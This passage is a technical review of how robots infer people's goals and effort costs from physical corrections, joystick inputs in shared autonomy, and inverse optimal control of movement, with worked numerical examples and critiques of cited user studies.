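Two pushes are then enough to find both unknowns, but the answer is sensitive to errors. If the second push is half a centimetre too short or too long, the inferred wish is 8.8 or 11.3 cm instead of 10. The calculation also assumes that effort is quadratic, which one could test by adding a third level of stiffness. Neither of the user studies described below varied the stiffness.

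### How the effort penalty drops out

A robot that doesn't know θ faces a Markov decision process in which part of the state is hidden. Solving it exactly takes far too long for a robot that has to react during a push. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore make five simplifications:

1. The robot plans as if it will know θ from the next moment on. It doesn't experiment to learn more, and it doesn't count on the person to push it.
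2. It keeps a single best estimate of θ instead of a probability for every possible value.
3. It converts the push into an intended path. To do this, it bends its planned path ξ_r smoothly in the direction of the push and treats the result, ξ_h, as the path the person wants. The squared distance between the two paths stands in for effort.
4. It assumes a maximum-entropy model, in which the probability of an intended path is exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²) divided by a normaliser. Φ adds up the features along a path, and the normaliser adds up the same expression over every path the person could have intended.
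5. It replaces the normaliser with exp(θ·Φ(ξ_r)), the value of that expression for the robot's own path.

The logarithm of the probability is then

θ·[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)] − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²

The effort term is the same for every θ, so it has no influence on which θ fits best. With a prior that keeps θ close to its initial value, the learning rule becomes

new θ = old θ + α[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)]

where α is the learning rate. If the intended path is lower than the planned one, the robot gives more weight to staying low and replans the rest of the task.

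The fifth step removes λ, so it appears in the model but not in the final rule. In the exact model, the normaliser depends on both θ and λ, because people with different goals would have put in different amounts of effort. Replacing the normaliser with its value for the robot's own path works best when that path is already nearly right, which is when people have the least reason to push.

In the 10 cm example, the exact model estimates the person's wish as (1 + λ) times the push. The simplified model also multiplies the push by a constant, but the learning rate sets that constant. A constant of 1 gives an estimate of 4 cm, and a constant of 2.5 gives 10 cm. The learning rate thus replaces λ, although the rule doesn't relate it to how hard the person finds pushing.

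This matters less if the person keeps correcting the robot, because a poor learning rate then mostly means more work for the person. With a factor of 1, the error shrinks from 10 cm to 6 cm, then to 3.6 cm, and is below 1 cm after five pushes. With a factor of 4, the robot overshoots to 16 cm and the person has to push it back up, but the error still shrinks by 40% each time. The errors grow only if the factor is above 5.

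But people may give up before the robot gets it right. Suppose this person also has a fixed cost of 10 for intervening at all, so an error of 5 cm or less is not worth correcting. With a factor of 1, they push twice and put up with the remaining 3.6 cm, and the robot keeps treating 6.4 cm as the correct shift.

### Tests in simulation and on a seven-joint arm

In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) first tested the simplifications on a simulated point that carried a cup across a plane. They compared the fast rule with a slower method that keeps a probability for each possible θ. When the simulated person followed the model, the normalised regret (the reward lost by not following the best path) was 0.62 for the fast rule and 0.55 for the slower method. The simplifications therefore did little harm, at least in a task with one unknown weight.

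In another simulation, the robot learned not to carry coffee over a laptop after four corrections. A robot that bent its path after each push, without learning a goal, needed more corrections and more effort from the person, because each push fixed only part of the path.

Ten people then worked with a real seven-joint arm carrying a cup. The arm made a different mistake in each of three tasks: it tilted the cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. Participants attempted each task twice with the learning robot and twice with a robot that returned to its original path after every push. With the learning robot, they used less force and spent less time pushing, and the cup's path was closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for all three differences).

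They also gave the learning robot much better ratings on seven-point scales, where higher is better:

| Rating | Robot that returned to its path | Robot that learned |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |

They didn't find it more predictable. One participant said that after a hard enough push, the robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

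These are large differences, but the comparison robot couldn't learn, so almost any sensible learning rule might have beaten it. The researchers also chose the goal, showed participants the desired path and asked them to achieve it with as little interaction as possible. The study therefore shows that people can teach this robot a simple goal with less work, but not whether the robot can discover how strongly people hold their own preferences, or whether keeping λ in the rule would have helped.

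### Pushes that change too much

It is hard to change only one aspect of a seven-joint arm's motion. Suppose a person pushes a cup closer to the table and accidentally tilts it, which changes the height feature by 0.3 and the tilt feature by 0.1. The rule above would adjust both weights, and the person would then have to correct the tilt.

Losey and colleagues therefore also tried a rule that assumes people want to change only one feature at a time. It updates the weight of the feature that changed most, which here is height. The rule works only if the features have comparable scales.

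In simulations, a clumsy person who tended to pull the cup towards their own body had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps under the original rule and 3.56 under the new one. When the simulated person made perfect corrections, the two rules worked equally well.

The results with 12 real people were more mixed. When both the height and the tilt were wrong at first, the one-feature rule learned weights closer to the correct ones. When only the height was wrong, it kept the tilt closer to correct but learned the height less accurately. In both tasks, it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo. But they didn't push with significantly less force or for significantly less time.

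A person may also knowingly accept a side effect to save effort. For example, they may let the cup tilt slightly if keeping it level would require a second hand. Neither rule accounts for this. The robot would infer that the person likes the tilt under the original rule, and would discard the tilt as a mistake under the one-feature rule.

Another solution is to let people move the objects instead of the robot. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the robot repeats the same motion while a person rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable. The correction can then only be about the object that moved. In a test with a cup next to a laptop, none of the models could learn from corrections to the arm that the laptop was the object to avoid, but one of them learned roughly the right preference from edits to the scene.

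The researchers generated the corrections themselves, so it is unclear how well this would work with ordinary users. They suggest another way to estimate λ, which they leave for future work: an edit that makes the motion only just acceptable could show how much a preference is worth relative to the cost of moving.

### Learning from several pushes together

A person correcting a robot sometimes has to make things worse with one push before making them better with another. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) give the example of two robot arms that carry a bag of groceries to the wrong place. A person can push only one arm at a time, and the first push squeezes or stretches the bag. A robot that interprets this push in isolation will infer that the person doesn't care about the bag.

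Li, Canberk and colleagues score the whole sequence of corrections by adding up the rewards of the paths that result from each correction, with less weight on earlier ones, and subtracting γ times the sum of the squared pushes. They then compare this score with the highest score possible for a sequence of the same length under the same θ. If the person could have done much better under some θ, that θ is unlikely to be their goal.

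The best possible score depends on the effort needed to reach it, so the effort weight stays in the calculation. In the 10 cm example, this method multiplies the push by 1 + γ, which gives the correct answer if γ is 1.5. But the researchers set γ in advance, so a wrong value would cause the same errors as before.

They tested the method with nine people who pushed two real arms. The robot had to decide which of three possible goals the person had:

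| Method | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| All corrections as a sequence | 82% |
| Only the final path | 53% |
| Each correction separately | 31% |

Treating each correction separately was no better than guessing. In a browser-based simulation with 15 other people, learning from only the final path worked about as well as learning from the sequence of corrections when there was one robot, but much worse when there were two. None of these comparisons changes γ alone, so they support learning from sequences but don't show how much the effort term contributes.

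### Treating a correction as an improvement

A learner doesn't need to know the effort weight λ if it draws a weaker conclusion from the correction. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, assume only that a corrected path is better than the one it replaced. In the 10 cm example, the learner concludes that a shift of 4 cm is better than none, which is true for anyone who wants a shift of more than 2 cm. This conclusion is correct for any λ, but it sets no upper limit on the shift the person wants.

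Wang and Fitzgerald also use the moments before a correction. One version of their method assumes that the person thinks the robot's behaviour is getting steadily worse until they intervene, and another assumes that they think it improves at first and then gets worse. They tested the method on 876 corrections from 120 people. Comparing the corrected path with the original was particularly useful for inferring the goal, and the moments before the correction were useful for predicting when people would intervene. Combining the two sources of information worked well for both tasks, even for people whose data the model hadn't seen.

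The timing of a push could help estimate the fixed cost of intervening. Someone who waits until the arm is 5 cm off may have a weak preference, or may have a strong one but dislike intervening. One of the compared methods learns a threshold for intervening, but a threshold learned from timing alone would probably not separate these two causes.

### Robots that adapt to the person's force

Another group of methods treats the person and the robot as players in a game, each with their own cost. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can lower their own cost by changing only their own strategy. In *A framework of human–robot coordination based on game theory and policy iteration*, by Li, Tee and colleagues, the robot estimates the person's objective from the force they apply and adapts its own objective to it.

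According to Losey and colleagues, the robot's cost in this method includes its distance from a set path, the person's effort and its own effort. The robot learns how to weigh these terms and becomes less stiff when the person pushes harder. It therefore learns how firmly to hold its path, whereas Bajcsy and colleagues' robot learns which path to take. When the person lets go, the game-playing robot resumes its original task.

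The game also changes how we should interpret a push. Suppose the robot already knows that the arm should move down 10 cm and shares the work, with an effort weight of its own:

| Robot's effort weight | Person's share | Robot's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from the robot | 4.0 cm | 0 cm | 4.0 cm |
| 1.5 | 2.9 cm | 2.9 cm | 5.7 cm |
| 0.1 | 0.6 cm | 8.6 cm | 9.1 cm |

The person has the same goal and the same λ in every row, but contributes much less when the robot does more. A learner that ignored the robot's contribution would infer that the person had almost no preference.

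The person's strategy can also change while they work with the robot. *Differential game theory for versatile physical human–robot interaction* (Li, Carboni and colleagues, 2019) combines a game-theoretic controller with an observer, an algorithm that estimates the partner's control law during the movement. The paper reports that the two partners can identify each other's control laws and complete the task with minimum effort. But as with the linear systems earlier, a person's control law doesn't necessarily determine their cost.

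More recent work also adapts to individuals. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* reports that control strategies differ from person to person but stay consistent over time, and that people interact differently when the robot's level of assistance changes. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) does not assume that people find the equilibrium. Its method prepares several models of people, each thinking a different number of steps ahead about their partner, and keeps updating which model best fits the person's recent behaviour. This could prevent a robot from mistaking a person's limited foresight for reluctance to push.

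### Should the robot inherit the person's reluctance?

Losey and colleagues note that effort could be another feature of the task, with λ as its weight. They list it separately to emphasise that the robot shouldn't rely on the person's help. The robot plans its path using only the task features.

This seems right for the 10 cm example. A robot that applied the person's entire cost to its own motion would lower the arm by 4 cm. But the person stopped at 4 cm because pushing further was too much work, and they don't have to push when the robot moves itself. The robot should therefore move the full 10 cm, or slightly less if its own motion has a cost.

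The robot's objective should still include keeping the person's effort low. This is a reason for the robot to learn from few pushes, make its arm easier to move, and do most of the work in a shared task. Rehabilitation is an exception, because a patient training a weak arm needs to make an effort.

Deciding what to do is harder when λ represents something other than physical effort. The person may have stopped at 4 cm because they were afraid of spilling the coffee, or because they assumed the robot had a good reason for its path, in which case they might not want it to go all the way to 10 cm. The formula can't distinguish these reasons, since after the third simplification it penalizes any departure from the robot's plan.

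Varying the stiffness would help here too. Someone held back by physical effort will push a softer arm further, while someone who trusts the robot's plan will still stop at about 4 cm. For the second person, the two-push calculation would give an effort weight near zero and a desired correction of about 4 cm, which is the correction the robot should make.

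## Steering an assistive arm with a joystick: a fixed cost per unit of time

Someone who steers a robot arm with a joystick has to show the robot where to go, whereas someone who pushes the arm is correcting a plan it already has. The robot can help the joystick user only if it can infer the goal from their inputs. A well-known method does this with a cost that has no effort term and instead adds a fixed penalty for every moment the hand is away from the goal. The designer chooses the size of this penalty, and if it is too large, a few inaccurate inputs can cause the robot to infer that the user wants the wrong object.

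### Two drivers for one arm

In shared autonomy, a person and a robot control the same machine together. A typical example is a wheelchair-mounted arm. Its hand can move in three directions and turn about three axes, but a joystick has only two axes, so the user has to switch between modes that connect the joystick to different movements. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a survey, describes the control channels available to people with motor impairments as noisy, tiring and able to carry little information. It describes fully manual control of such arms as slow and often impractical, but also warns that users can feel disempowered when a robot misinterprets their goal.

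Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, assume that the user wants one of several objects whose positions the robot knows. At each time step, the user's cost is

α if d > δ
αd/δ if d ≤ δ

where d is the distance from the robot's hand to the target and δ is the radius within which the cost starts to fall. Far from the target, this is purely a time penalty. Moving the joystick costs the user nothing. Javdani and colleagues wrote this cost by hand and call it a baseline rather than the best choice.

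### How a joystick input becomes evidence

The robot uses a maximum-entropy model, in which an input becomes exponentially less likely as its excess cost rises. The excess cost is how much the input raises the total cost of reaching a goal, compared with the best input.

Suppose object A is far to the left of the hand, B is far to the right, and the hand moves one unit per time step. If the user wants A, a step to the left wastes nothing. If they want B, the same step wastes the time it takes and puts the hand one step further away, so its excess cost is 2α. The step therefore favours A over B by a factor of

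exp(2α)

which is 2.7 for α = 0.5 and 7.4 for α = 1. If the user doesn't touch the joystick, they lose α whichever object they want, so a pause tells the robot nothing.

Most objects don't lie in opposite directions. A step at an angle θ to the direction of a distant goal has an excess cost of about α(1 − cos θ). If A and B are 30° apart and α = 1, a step straight towards A favours A over B by a factor of only 1.14. On a cluttered table, the robot may therefore be unable to infer the goal with confidence until the hand has almost reached it.

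In this model, α sets both the user's impatience and the accuracy of their inputs. If the user can only step left or right, α = 0.5 implies that they step in the correct direction 73% of the time, and α = 1 implies 88%. Suppose a user steps correctly 73% of the time, but the designer has chosen α = 1. After two steps to the left, the robot assigns a 98% probability to the user wanting A. The correct probability is 88%, so the robot will be wrong more than six times as often as its estimate implies. A single α can't represent a user with a tremor who hates waiting but gives inaccurate inputs.

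The robot also has to avoid treating its own movements as evidence of the user's goal. According to Javdani and colleagues, many prediction methods save time by using only the hand's starting and current positions. Suppose α is 0.5, the user makes one step towards A and lets go, and the robot then moves four more steps towards A by itself. A method based only on the hand's position would favour A by a factor of 148, although the user's input supports a factor of only 2.7. Javdani and colleagues prevent this feedback loop by calculating the probabilities from the user's inputs alone.

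### Helping before the goal is clear

Since the goal is hidden, the best action depends on the probability of each goal and on what the robot might learn later. Solving this exactly takes too long, so Javdani and colleagues use hindsight optimisation. For each possible goal, the robot calculates the cost of an action as if it will learn the true goal at the next time step. It then averages these costs, weighting each by the goal's probability, and moves in the direction that reduces the average.

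The robot that learned from physical pushes used the same simplification. The assistive arm never experiments to learn more, which seems acceptable because the user is providing inputs anyway. In the experiments, the arm also plans as if the user will stop steering and leave the rest of the task to it.

The robot's own cost has one more term, the squared difference between its action and the user's command. Far from all the goals, we can then approximate the robot's action as

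action = user's command + (α/2) × Σ p(g)e(g)

where p(g) is the probability of goal g and e(g) is an arrow of length one that points towards it. With two equally likely objects in opposite directions, the arrows cancel and the robot simply follows the user. If the objects are 30° to either side of straight ahead, their sideways parts cancel but their forward parts don't. The robot helps the hand forward with 87% of the strength it would use if it were certain of the goal.

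In the formula, α also determines how strongly the robot intervenes. Suppose the robot is certain that the user wants A, but the user steers at full speed in the opposite direction, towards B. With α = 1, the hand still moves towards B at half speed. With α = 2, it stands still. An excessive time penalty thus makes the robot both overconfident and too hard to overrule. The designer could avoid this by giving the squared difference its own weight, so that the robot could be confident about the user's goal and still intervene gently.

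### Predicting first and blending afterwards

An older approach predicts the most likely goal and then mixes the user's command with the robot's:

action = (1 − β) × user's command + β × robot's command

In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) study how to choose β, the robot's share of control. They conclude from a user study that β should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* uses inverse reinforcement learning to predict the goal.

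For their comparison, Javdani and colleagues used a confidence measure from Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments. It is zero when the nearest target is further than a set distance D, and rises linearly to one at the target. The user therefore gets no help at the start of a reach, even when every object lies in the same direction.

Blending two safe inputs can also produce an unsafe one, as *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out. If a vase stands in the way, the user may steer to the left of it while the robot plans to go to the right, and the average of the two goes straight into the vase. Hindsight optimisation wouldn't automatically solve this, because the cost that Javdani and colleagues tested doesn't penalise collisions.

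Some predictors penalize motion instead of time. Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, mention the sum of squared velocities along a path as a useful rule of thumb for predicting goals. If two movements take the same time, this sum makes a 10 cm detour count 2.6 times as much when the object is 60 cm away as when it is 20 cm away. With a constant time penalty and a constant speed, the detour counts the same in both cases. Like effort in free reaching, the sum of squared velocities needs either a fixed duration or an added time penalty.

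### Faster, but not better liked

Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimisation with blending in ten people who had experience with robots but hadn't used this system. Participants steered a robot arm to a canteen, a block and a cup, using one joystick for horizontal movement and another for height. The robot rotated the hand into position for the grasp automatically. Both methods predicted the goal in the same way.

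Participants grasped the objects faster (p = 0.006) and used less joystick input (p = 0.021) with hindsight optimisation. But their average preference rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimisation). They also scored blending slightly higher when asked whether they would like to use each system (4.9 compared with 4.1). Neither difference was statistically significant with only ten people, but the researchers had expected a clear preference for the faster system.

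If users cared only about reaching the object, saving effort and saving time, they should have preferred hindsight optimisation. They recognised that it was faster, but they also felt less in control, and one participant disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own. In earlier studies where people preferred more control, the systems they compared were about equally fast, so choosing control didn't slow them down. If the trend in this study is real, the model lacks a cost for losing control.

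Some participants who preferred hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the work. One of them never steered along the direction in which all three objects lay, because the robot always moved that way without help. Participants who preferred blending often steered against the robot. For one of them, the researchers calculated what the robot would have done if it had known the correct object, and found that the user would still sometimes have opposed it, so better goal prediction wouldn't have removed the conflict. The hand-written cost apparently didn't describe how this person wanted to reach the object.

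Both groups also violated the model's assumption that users choose their inputs as if the robot weren't helping. When a user steers against the robot, part of their input may be compensation for an unwanted movement, but the robot treats all of it as evidence about the goal.

A designer can penalize interference by subtracting λ from the robot's reward whenever it overrides the user, as Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021) do in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*. Their algorithm raises λ after each intervention and lowers it after each time step without one. If the designer allows interventions in 10% of time steps, each increase is nine times as large as each decrease, so λ stops drifting when the robot intervenes 10% of the time. The designer chooses the intervention rate instead of guessing λ, but the method doesn't infer how much a particular person minds being overruled.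 The tests couldn't measure this either, because they used simulated players of two video games.

### Detours that come from the interface

Under the assumed cost, every detour counts as evidence that the user wants a different goal, but people with disabilities often have no direct route. Suppose cup A is 40 cm ahead of the hand and 30 cm to the left, and cup B is 60 cm straight ahead. The user wants A, but their current control mode moves the hand only forwards and backwards, so they drive forward 40 cm and then switch to the mode for moving left.

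If one time step moves the hand 5 cm, the direct route to A takes 10 steps and the user's route takes 14, eight forward and six to the left. The robot's model doesn't include control modes, so it attributes the four extra steps to a preference for B. Before the user switches modes, it favours B by a factor of exp(4α), which is 7.4 for α = 0.5 and 55 for α = 1. The robot will then steer the hand away from the cup the user wants.

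A time penalty that took the interface into account would give a better answer. A user who can move the arm in only one direction at a time needs all 14 steps to reach A, so driving forward first wastes no time and is no evidence for either cup. Switching to the left–right mode would then be evidence for A, because a user heading for B doesn't need it. The time penalty can be the same size in both models, and the first goes wrong because it includes routes that the user can't take.

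A tremor also causes detours, but its errors are more or less random. A smaller α can account for them, although the robot then needs more inputs to recognise the goal. A smaller α doesn't solve the problem with control modes. In the example, α = 0.1 still favours the wrong cup by a factor of 1.5, and the errors don't average out because the interface pushes every input in the same direction.

The correct α may also change from day to day. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) reports on a 39-year-old man with quadriplegia who used electrical signals from his muscles to control a robot at home for twelve days. How accurately the system recognised his gestures varied daily, partly because of his condition. An α that was right on one day could have made the robot overconfident on the next.

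### Choosing the control mode

Switching modes takes time, so a robot can also use a time penalty to choose when to switch for the user. *LAMS* (2025) describes a method by Herlant and colleagues that searches for the quickest sequence of movements and switches. The search becomes impractical for arms with many joints because the number of possible sequences grows too quickly. *LAMS* itself uses a large language model to choose the mode.

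Gopinath and Argall instead choose the mode in which the next input will reveal most about the user's goal. In the example with the two cups, this would be the left–right mode, since a push to the left would immediately make B much less likely. The algorithm simulates a movement in each direction, predicts how the goal probabilities will change, and selects the mode that separates them best.

Eight people tested this with a robot arm, using either a joystick with five control modes or a headrest with three switches and seven modes. They could press a button to request the most informative mode. With the headrest, they needed significantly fewer button presses in total. With the joystick, they switched modes themselves less often, but their requests offset that reduction. Completion times didn't differ significantly with either device.

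Gopinath and Argall suggest that the chosen modes helped by letting the robot recognise the goal and take over more of the work. The evidence for this is weak, because the robot's average share of control was 0.27 with the feature and 0.25 without it, not a significant difference. The headrest result may have a simpler explanation. Headrest users had to cycle through the modes one at a time, whereas a request took them straight to a mode that was often useful. Participants completed 92.5% of the trials with the feature and 97.9% without it, so fewer button presses didn't clearly mean better performance.

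Changing the interface can save time without inferring users' goals. *Point and Go* (2025) redesigned the control modes and reports that users finished tasks 31% faster, with 41% fewer pauses and 33% fewer mode switches. The redesign could also make goal inference easier if users' paths now depend less on the interface and more on where they want to go.

### Goals that aren't on the list

The robot's probabilities must add up to one, so it will always rate some object on its list as likely, even if the user wants something else. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a user who wanted to open a drawer when the robot's list contained only a notepad and a tape measure. The notepad was next to the drawer, so the user's first inputs made it look like the goal. When the user turned towards the drawer, the robot kept pulling towards the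 notepad, and the arm got stuck between them.

In the model with opposite goals, the user could end such a conflict by continuing to steer, because every input would raise the probability the robot assigns to the true goal. Here, continuing to steer doesn't help, because the robot assigns the drawer no probability that could increase. A lower α would make the robot easier to overrule, but the robot would still be helping with the wrong task.

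Jonnavittula and Losey therefore have the robot learn from repetition, reasoning that people do the same important tasks every day. A neural network compares the user's current inputs with earlier sessions and reproduces what the user did then. A second network estimates whether the current behaviour resembles anything in those sessions, and the robot returns control to the user if it doesn't.

In a study with ten people, the method reduced the time users spent steering to known objects about as much as a standard method that already had a list of goals. After three to six repetitions, it also learned to help users reach for a new cup and open the drawer. The robot could still assist with the original objects afterward.

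This is imitation learning, so it needs no assumption about α or any other cost. But it can't distinguish what people want from what the interface makes them do. A robot that learned from the user with the two cups would probably drive forward and then left, although it can move diagonally. Copying makes more sense when the user has a reason for the detour, such as keeping the hand away from a vase.

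Users can also change their minds. The method with the fixed time penalty accumulates evidence over the whole reach, so after ten steps towards A, a user who now wants B has to take ten steps the other way to make the robot undecided, whatever the value of α. Gopinath and Argall let old evidence fade when the user stops giving inputs. In 500 simulated trials with changing goals and interrupted signals, their method identified the correct goal 87% of the time, as did a standard method that allows for goal changes. A method that retained old evidence did so 59% of the time.

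Experimenters have started to include goal changes in tests with people. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), twelve participants steered a robot towards items of stationery and switched to another item when they heard a prompt. The experiment compares ordinary blending with a version in which the robot also communicates with the user. This communication might help people notice a wrong prediction before they have to steer against it.

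*BlenDAgger* (2026) gives the person more control when their input differs from the robot's planned action, when the robot is uncertain, or when the person pushes the control device hard. A rule like this could prevent the deadlock at the drawer, because the robot would yield as the person turned away from the notepad. But the robot would also yield to a tremor, because the rule doesn't account for whether the person intended the input.

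Some preferences are easier to learn by asking. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) used ordinary-language feedback from ten adults with severe physical impairments in a simulated meal-preparation task to learn how fast the robot should move, how close it should come and how often it should notify them. The researchers operated the arm themselves, so the study doesn't test joystick control. But a person who says the robot should slow down gives information about speed that a fixed time penalty would miss, and can do so without steering.

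## Simulated walking and other tests of a wrong cost form

Researchers don't know the true cost behind a joystick user's inputs or any other human movement, so they can check whether an inferred cost reproduces the movement but not whether its weights are right. In a simulation, they choose the weights themselves and can check both. Rebula, Schaal and colleagues (2019) did this for a simulated walker in *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking*, then deliberately introduced faults into the analysis. With the fault that caused the largest errors in the weights, the inferred cost still reproduced the gait almost perfectly.

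### A walker with known weights

The walker has a torso, two thighs and two shins, and moves in a vertical plane on point-like feet. Motors turn its hips and knees. The total cost has three terms, all control costs: squared hip torque, squared knee torque and the squared rate of change of the torques. Constraints take the place of a task cost and time penalty, requiring the walker to keep a set speed and end each step in a position from which it can repeat the step.

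Rebula and colleagues computed the best gait for four sets of weights. One set weighted the three costs equally, and each of the others emphasised one of them. The gaits had these costs before weighting:

| Gait | Hip torque | Knee torque | Torque rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.0975 | 0.0809 | 0.0142 |
| Emphasis on hip torque | 0.0360 | 0.204 | 0.0351 |
| Emphasis on knee torque | 0.192 | 0.0331 | 0.0206 |
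| Emphasis on torque rate | 0.112 | 0.0897 | 0.00307 |

The inverse method sees a single step and works as follows:

1. Generate random variations of the step and replace each one with the nearest movement that the walker could really make.
2. Find weights under which the observed step costs less than all of these competitors, paying most attention to the close ones.
3. Compute the best gait for those weights and add it to the competitors.
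4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 25 times, then report the weights whose gait came closest to the observed one.

Comparing the observed gait with the other gaits in the table narrows down the weights. Suppose the analyst observes the equal-weights gait, already knows that knee torque and torque rate have weights of 1, and wants the weight on hip torque. The gait with the emphasis on hip torque reduces the hip cost by 0.0615 and raises the other two costs by a combined 0.144. If the hip weight were above 2.34, that gait would have had a lower total cost than the observed one. The gait with the emphasis on knee torque rules out hip weights below 0.44 in the same way. Gaits closer to the observed one narrow the range further.

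### Good gaits with wrong weights

With the correct model and the correct list of costs, the average error in the weights was below 1%, both at the original speed and at a faster one. Rebula and colleagues then introduced four faults, one at a time:

| Fault in the analysis | Error in the weights | Error in the gait |
|---|---|---|
| None | Below 1% | Small |
| Three irrelevant candidate costs | Largest | Small |
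| 5% measurement noise | Smallest of the four faults | Largest |
| 10% too much mass in each leg segment | In between | Large |
| Speed constraint 10% too high | In between | Large |

The small gait errors were about a tenth the size of the large ones. An analyst who judged the results by gait alone would make the mistake of trusting the analysis with the irrelevant costs and distrusting the noisy one.

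The irrelevant costs were the angle of the torso, the difference between the step length and a preset value, and the height of the swinging foot. They received substantial weight only when the three true weights were equal. In that case, the method tried weights close to the correct ones but reported others because their gait fitted slightly better. Rebula and colleagues explain that a combination of the costs on step length and foot height had nearly the same effect as the true costs. They suggest penalising the absolute size of the weights, which favours solutions with few costs. That should help if people minimise only a few things, though the penalty could also keep an irrelevant cost and discard a real one.

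Noise had little effect on the accuracy of the weights, probably because the method first replaces impossible movements with possible ones, which smooths the recording. The optimality-residual methods that failed with noise of 0.1° lacked this step. With the wrong mass or the wrong speed, the method still identified the most heavily weighted cost. Its worst errors occurred when it chose early gaits that happened to fit better than later ones with nearly correct weights, so choosing by fit again made the answer worse.

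These results come from one simple walker without ankles, and Rebula and colleagues advise repeating such a test for every new model and behaviour.

### A wrong form that fits perfectly

In all four tests, the analyst's list included every true cost in its correct form. This is unlikely in a real analysis. Rebula and colleagues mention that squared torque and cubed torque would be hard to distinguish using data from a single trial, and a small example shows why.

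Suppose a person has to produce 3 units of torque with the hip and knee together, and minimises the cube of the hip torque plus four times the cube of the knee torque. The best split is 2 units from the hip and 1 from the knee. An analyst who assumes squared torques can reproduce this split exactly by weighting the knee term twice as heavily as the hip term. Raising the required torque to 6 units doesn't expose the mistake, because both models predict 4 units from the hip and 2 from the knee.

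Changing the leverage does expose the wrong effort cost. If each unit of knee torque counts double towards the required 3, the analyst predicts 1 unit from each joint, but the person uses 1.24 from the hip and 0.88 from the knee. Similarly, the exoskeleton experiment could distinguish between two measures of effort by adding drag but not by adding mass. Without such a change, a wrong effort cost can go unnoticed. For example, the analyst who confused squared acceleration with squared jerk fitted every reaching time but misjudged the cost of time.

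### When a limit looks like a preference

People also avoid movements because they can't make them. For example, a person might directly set the speed of the pointer, with a true ratio q/r of 4, on a device that allows at most 10 cm per second. Starting 10 cm from the mark, the person would like to move at 20 cm per second, but the pointer travels at a constant 10 cm per second until it is 5 cm away, then slows down.

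The pointer's acceleration is zero during that first half-second. Because the optimality condition is r × acceleration = q × position, a residual method that ignores the limit gives q = 0, as if the person didn't care about the mark. Fitting a feedback gain to the same half-second gives a ratio of 1.65. An analyst who knows about the limit can conclude only that the ratio is at least 4, and needs the slower part of the movement to find the exact value.

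*Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger, 2019) presents a method that learns limits and weights together. The method takes its candidate limits from the extremes of the recorded data. For example, the largest recorded shoulder angle becomes a possible maximum. It then computes Lagrange multipliers for each candidate, which measure how strongly the limit restricts the movement. If the multipliers sum to almost zero, the method discards the limit.

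In a simulation, a controller moved a pendulum with at most 5 newton-metres of torque. The researchers inferred the cost weights from different two-second stretches of the motion. The version of the method without torque limits returned wrong weights when a stretch included time at the limit, while the version with limits returned weights close to the true ones for every stretch.

They also tested the method on three people who held one end of a jointed wooden object while a robot held the other. The robot moved its end and stopped, and the person then moved the handle until two of the object's joints were back at marked angles. The model's cost consisted of squared errors in those two angles and squared speeds of the person's shoulder and elbow joints. Each person made 15 movements, and the researchers predicted each one from the other 14. The average errors in the joint angles were:

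| Person | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96° | 0.78° |
| 2 | 3.26° | 2.45° |
| 3 | 1.87° | 1.56° |

The limits, nearly all of them on the shoulder, reduced the errors by 17% to 25%. Without limits, a person's errors varied from movement to movement by about half their average, so differences of this size are only suggestive. The model also took the first and last positions from the recording, which made prediction easier. It covered only the first 1.2 seconds of each movement, because people then began to make small corrections that a plan made in advance can't explain.

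The weights hardly changed when Menner and colleagues added the limits. Leaving out the limits therefore damaged the predictions for these people more than it damaged the inferred goal, unlike in the pendulum simulation. The weights are hard to interpret in any case. Relative to the control cost, the third person's weights on the target angles were about 10,000 times smaller than the first person's. This need not mean that the third person cared less about the targets, because the modeled movement ends at the recorded position whatever the weights are.

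Learning limits from data can also cause the opposite mistake, which is to treat a preference as a limit. The largest shoulder angle in 15 movements may be the largest the person can reach, or only the largest they like to use. A target that requires a larger angle would help distinguish the two, because if the person reaches it, the earlier maximum was only a preference.

In the walking model, the knee has a stop that holds a straight leg without motor torque. An analyst who forgot the stop would attribute the holding torque to the motor and infer too low a weight on knee torque. Rebula and colleagues recommend trying several combinations of limits and checking which one gives consistent weights across experiments.

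### Checking whether any mixture could work

All these methods return weights even if the candidate costs cannot explain the movement. Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, therefore suggest that, before estimating any weights, researchers measure the distance between the recorded movement and the nearest movement that is optimal for some mixture of the candidates.

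In the two-cost version of the bar task, cost A was lowest for a touch at 10 cm and cost B for one at 40 cm. Mixtures of the two can explain every height in between and no others. If a person touches the bar at 50 cm, the closest prediction that any choice of weights can give is 10 cm away.

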